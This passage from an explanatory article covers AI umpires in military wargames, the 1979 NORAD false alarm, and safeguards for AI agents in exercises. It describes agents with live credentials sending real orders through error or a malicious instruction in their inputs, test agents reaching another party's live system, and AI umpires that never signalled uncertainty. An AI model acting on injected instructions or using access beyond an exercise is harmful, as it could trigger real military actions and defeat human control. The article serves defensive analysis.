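In an exercise with 20 important rulings, a free umpire would therefore reverse about three on a second run, and a semi-rigid umpire would reverse about one or fewer. A student whose flank attack fails on one of those three may conclude that the plan was bad when the ruling was just unlucky. Showing students the odds as well as the result would help prevent this.

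Totals can hide these changes. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out. Conclusions that rest on few rulings change most easily. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed every time an umpire ruled again.

Epstein gives human adjudicators two jobs. Before play, they design the procedure, including how far the AI may depart from the rules. Afterwards, someone who did not write the rules audits a sample of the AI's rulings. People should choose that sample themselves, because the AI umpires gave no useful sign of which cases were hard. Panel members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, and the spread of their estimates did not help predict which outcomes the panel would change.

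The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Epstein's consultancy runs such exercises. Because the games were scripted, no player reacted to a ruling. His results measure how much AI rulings vary, but not which are right. To test that, he plans to have two experienced wargamers judge 40 of the actions without seeing the AI's rulings. Until someone does this, the case for semi-rigid umpires is that their rulings vary less, though those rulings could be consistently wrong.

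### The alarm of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, American air-defence aircraft took off in response to a false warning of a missile attack. Somebody had mistakenly sent a recorded attack scenario outside the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada. According to a US diplomatic account from the time, cited by Eurasia Review, built-in checks showed in less than six minutes that the warning was false. Controllers recalled the aircraft, none of which carried nuclear weapons. No strategic nuclear unit had raised its alert level.

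The scenario itself may have been good. The error was that it went to the wrong place, so expert review of its contents would not have prevented the alarm. Checks can expose a mistake like this only if they use information from outside the exercise, because a second screen showing the same recording would have matched the first.

Outsiders can also mistake an exercise for a real operation, and better labels inside the military's own computers would not prevent that. During NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983, Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures, and a later US intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared a real attack.

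### One invented strike, three reports

AI offers new ways to repeat the 1979 mistake. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical chain, which runs as follows:

1. The script of a multinational exercise includes a fictional missile strike.
2. One AI assistant summarises the event, and the exercise label drops out.
3. A second assistant turns the summary into a staff briefing.
4. A third retrieves the briefing as background and proposes an urgent response.
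5. An officer sees three consistent documents and takes them as three confirmations.

A calculation shows why the last step is so dangerous. Suppose the officer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a strike has happened, and a report of a strike is ten times as likely if one has happened as if none has. One report should raise the officer's estimate to about 9%, and three independent reports should raise it to about 91%. If three documents repeat the same report, the estimate should still be about 9%, or 1% if that report came from an exercise script.

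Someone has to confirm that the event happened outside the exercise. The officer's approval doesn't solve the problem, just as approval didn't at Minab.

A training agent with a password for a live messaging system could also send a real order directly, without an officer's involvement, because of a mistake or a malicious instruction in something it reads. The Hugging Face break-in shows that AI agents in a test can reach somebody else's live system, though it was not military and did not involve a lost label.

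According to Eurasia Review, the public announcements of two 2026 exercises mentioned no breach caused by AI. One was NATO's STEADFAST DUEL 2026, which had about 8,000 participants. In the other, the US Army's III Armored Corps tried AI planning tools with British and Polish partners. The absence of any reported breach is mildly reassuring, though one would not expect such announcements to mention faults.

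### Labels, credentials and fault tests

Eurasia Review proposes three safeguards. A provenance label should stay with each fictional event through every summary, export and exchange between countries. Training agents should have credentials that work only for the exercise and then expire. Exercise directors should deliberately cause faults to test the first two safeguards.

| What goes wrong | Lasting label | Exercise-only credential |
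|---|---|---|
| A summary omits the word "exercise" | Helps, if the label is stored separately from the text | No help |
| An officer repeats a fictional report over the telephone | No help | No help |
| A training agent sends an order to a real unit | Helps only if the receiving system checks it | Blocks the order |
| A training account stays open after the exercise | No help | Blocks further use once it expires |

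A label inside the text is easy to lose, because a language model writes new sentences and may drop a repeated heading. Ordinary software should therefore attach the label to the file and copy it to anything made from that file. Keeping the label out of the text may also avoid changing how an AI enemy plays. Chupilkin did not test the word "exercise", but if one sentence about testing can change how readily a model starts a war, a reminder that the war is fictional might also affect the AI enemy's play.

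Labelling is harder when a document mixes real and invented events. If a briefing combines nine real reports with one invented strike, marking all of it as fictional could lead staff to ignore a real emergency, so each statement needs its own label. If a label is missing, staff should trace the source rather than assume the event is real.

Credentials are the more dependable safeguard against unauthorised actions, because the receiving system enforces them whatever the agent has been told. Live exercises need real ships and aircraft, so total separation would be impractical. Eurasia Review suggests that each permission should name the approved effects, the responsible authority and the time it ends. For example, an agent might be allowed to send practice routes to one ship until six on Friday evening. Such permissions would not have prevented the 1979 alarm, in which people responded to a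 false report, so a force also needs the labels.

For the fault tests, staff would remove a label, replay an old briefing or send a simulated order towards a protected live service. They would then record what the system blocked, what reached a person, whether other agents carried on after the first one stopped, and how long it took to regain control. A few successes would not prove much, since even twenty trials without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about one in seven.

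These proposals come from a commentary and have no trial results to support them. Eurasia Review notes that NATO's revised AI strategy calls for traceability and for testing across national systems, but does not require this test. The credentials limit what software can do outside the game and leave the enemy as difficult as before, so they should not make exercises slow and artificial, as some people will object that extra controls do. Tracing unlabelled reports will take staff time, and commanders may be tempted to skip it. During the fault tests, a fake order sent towards a live service might get through, so staff should run the tests on an isolated copy first.
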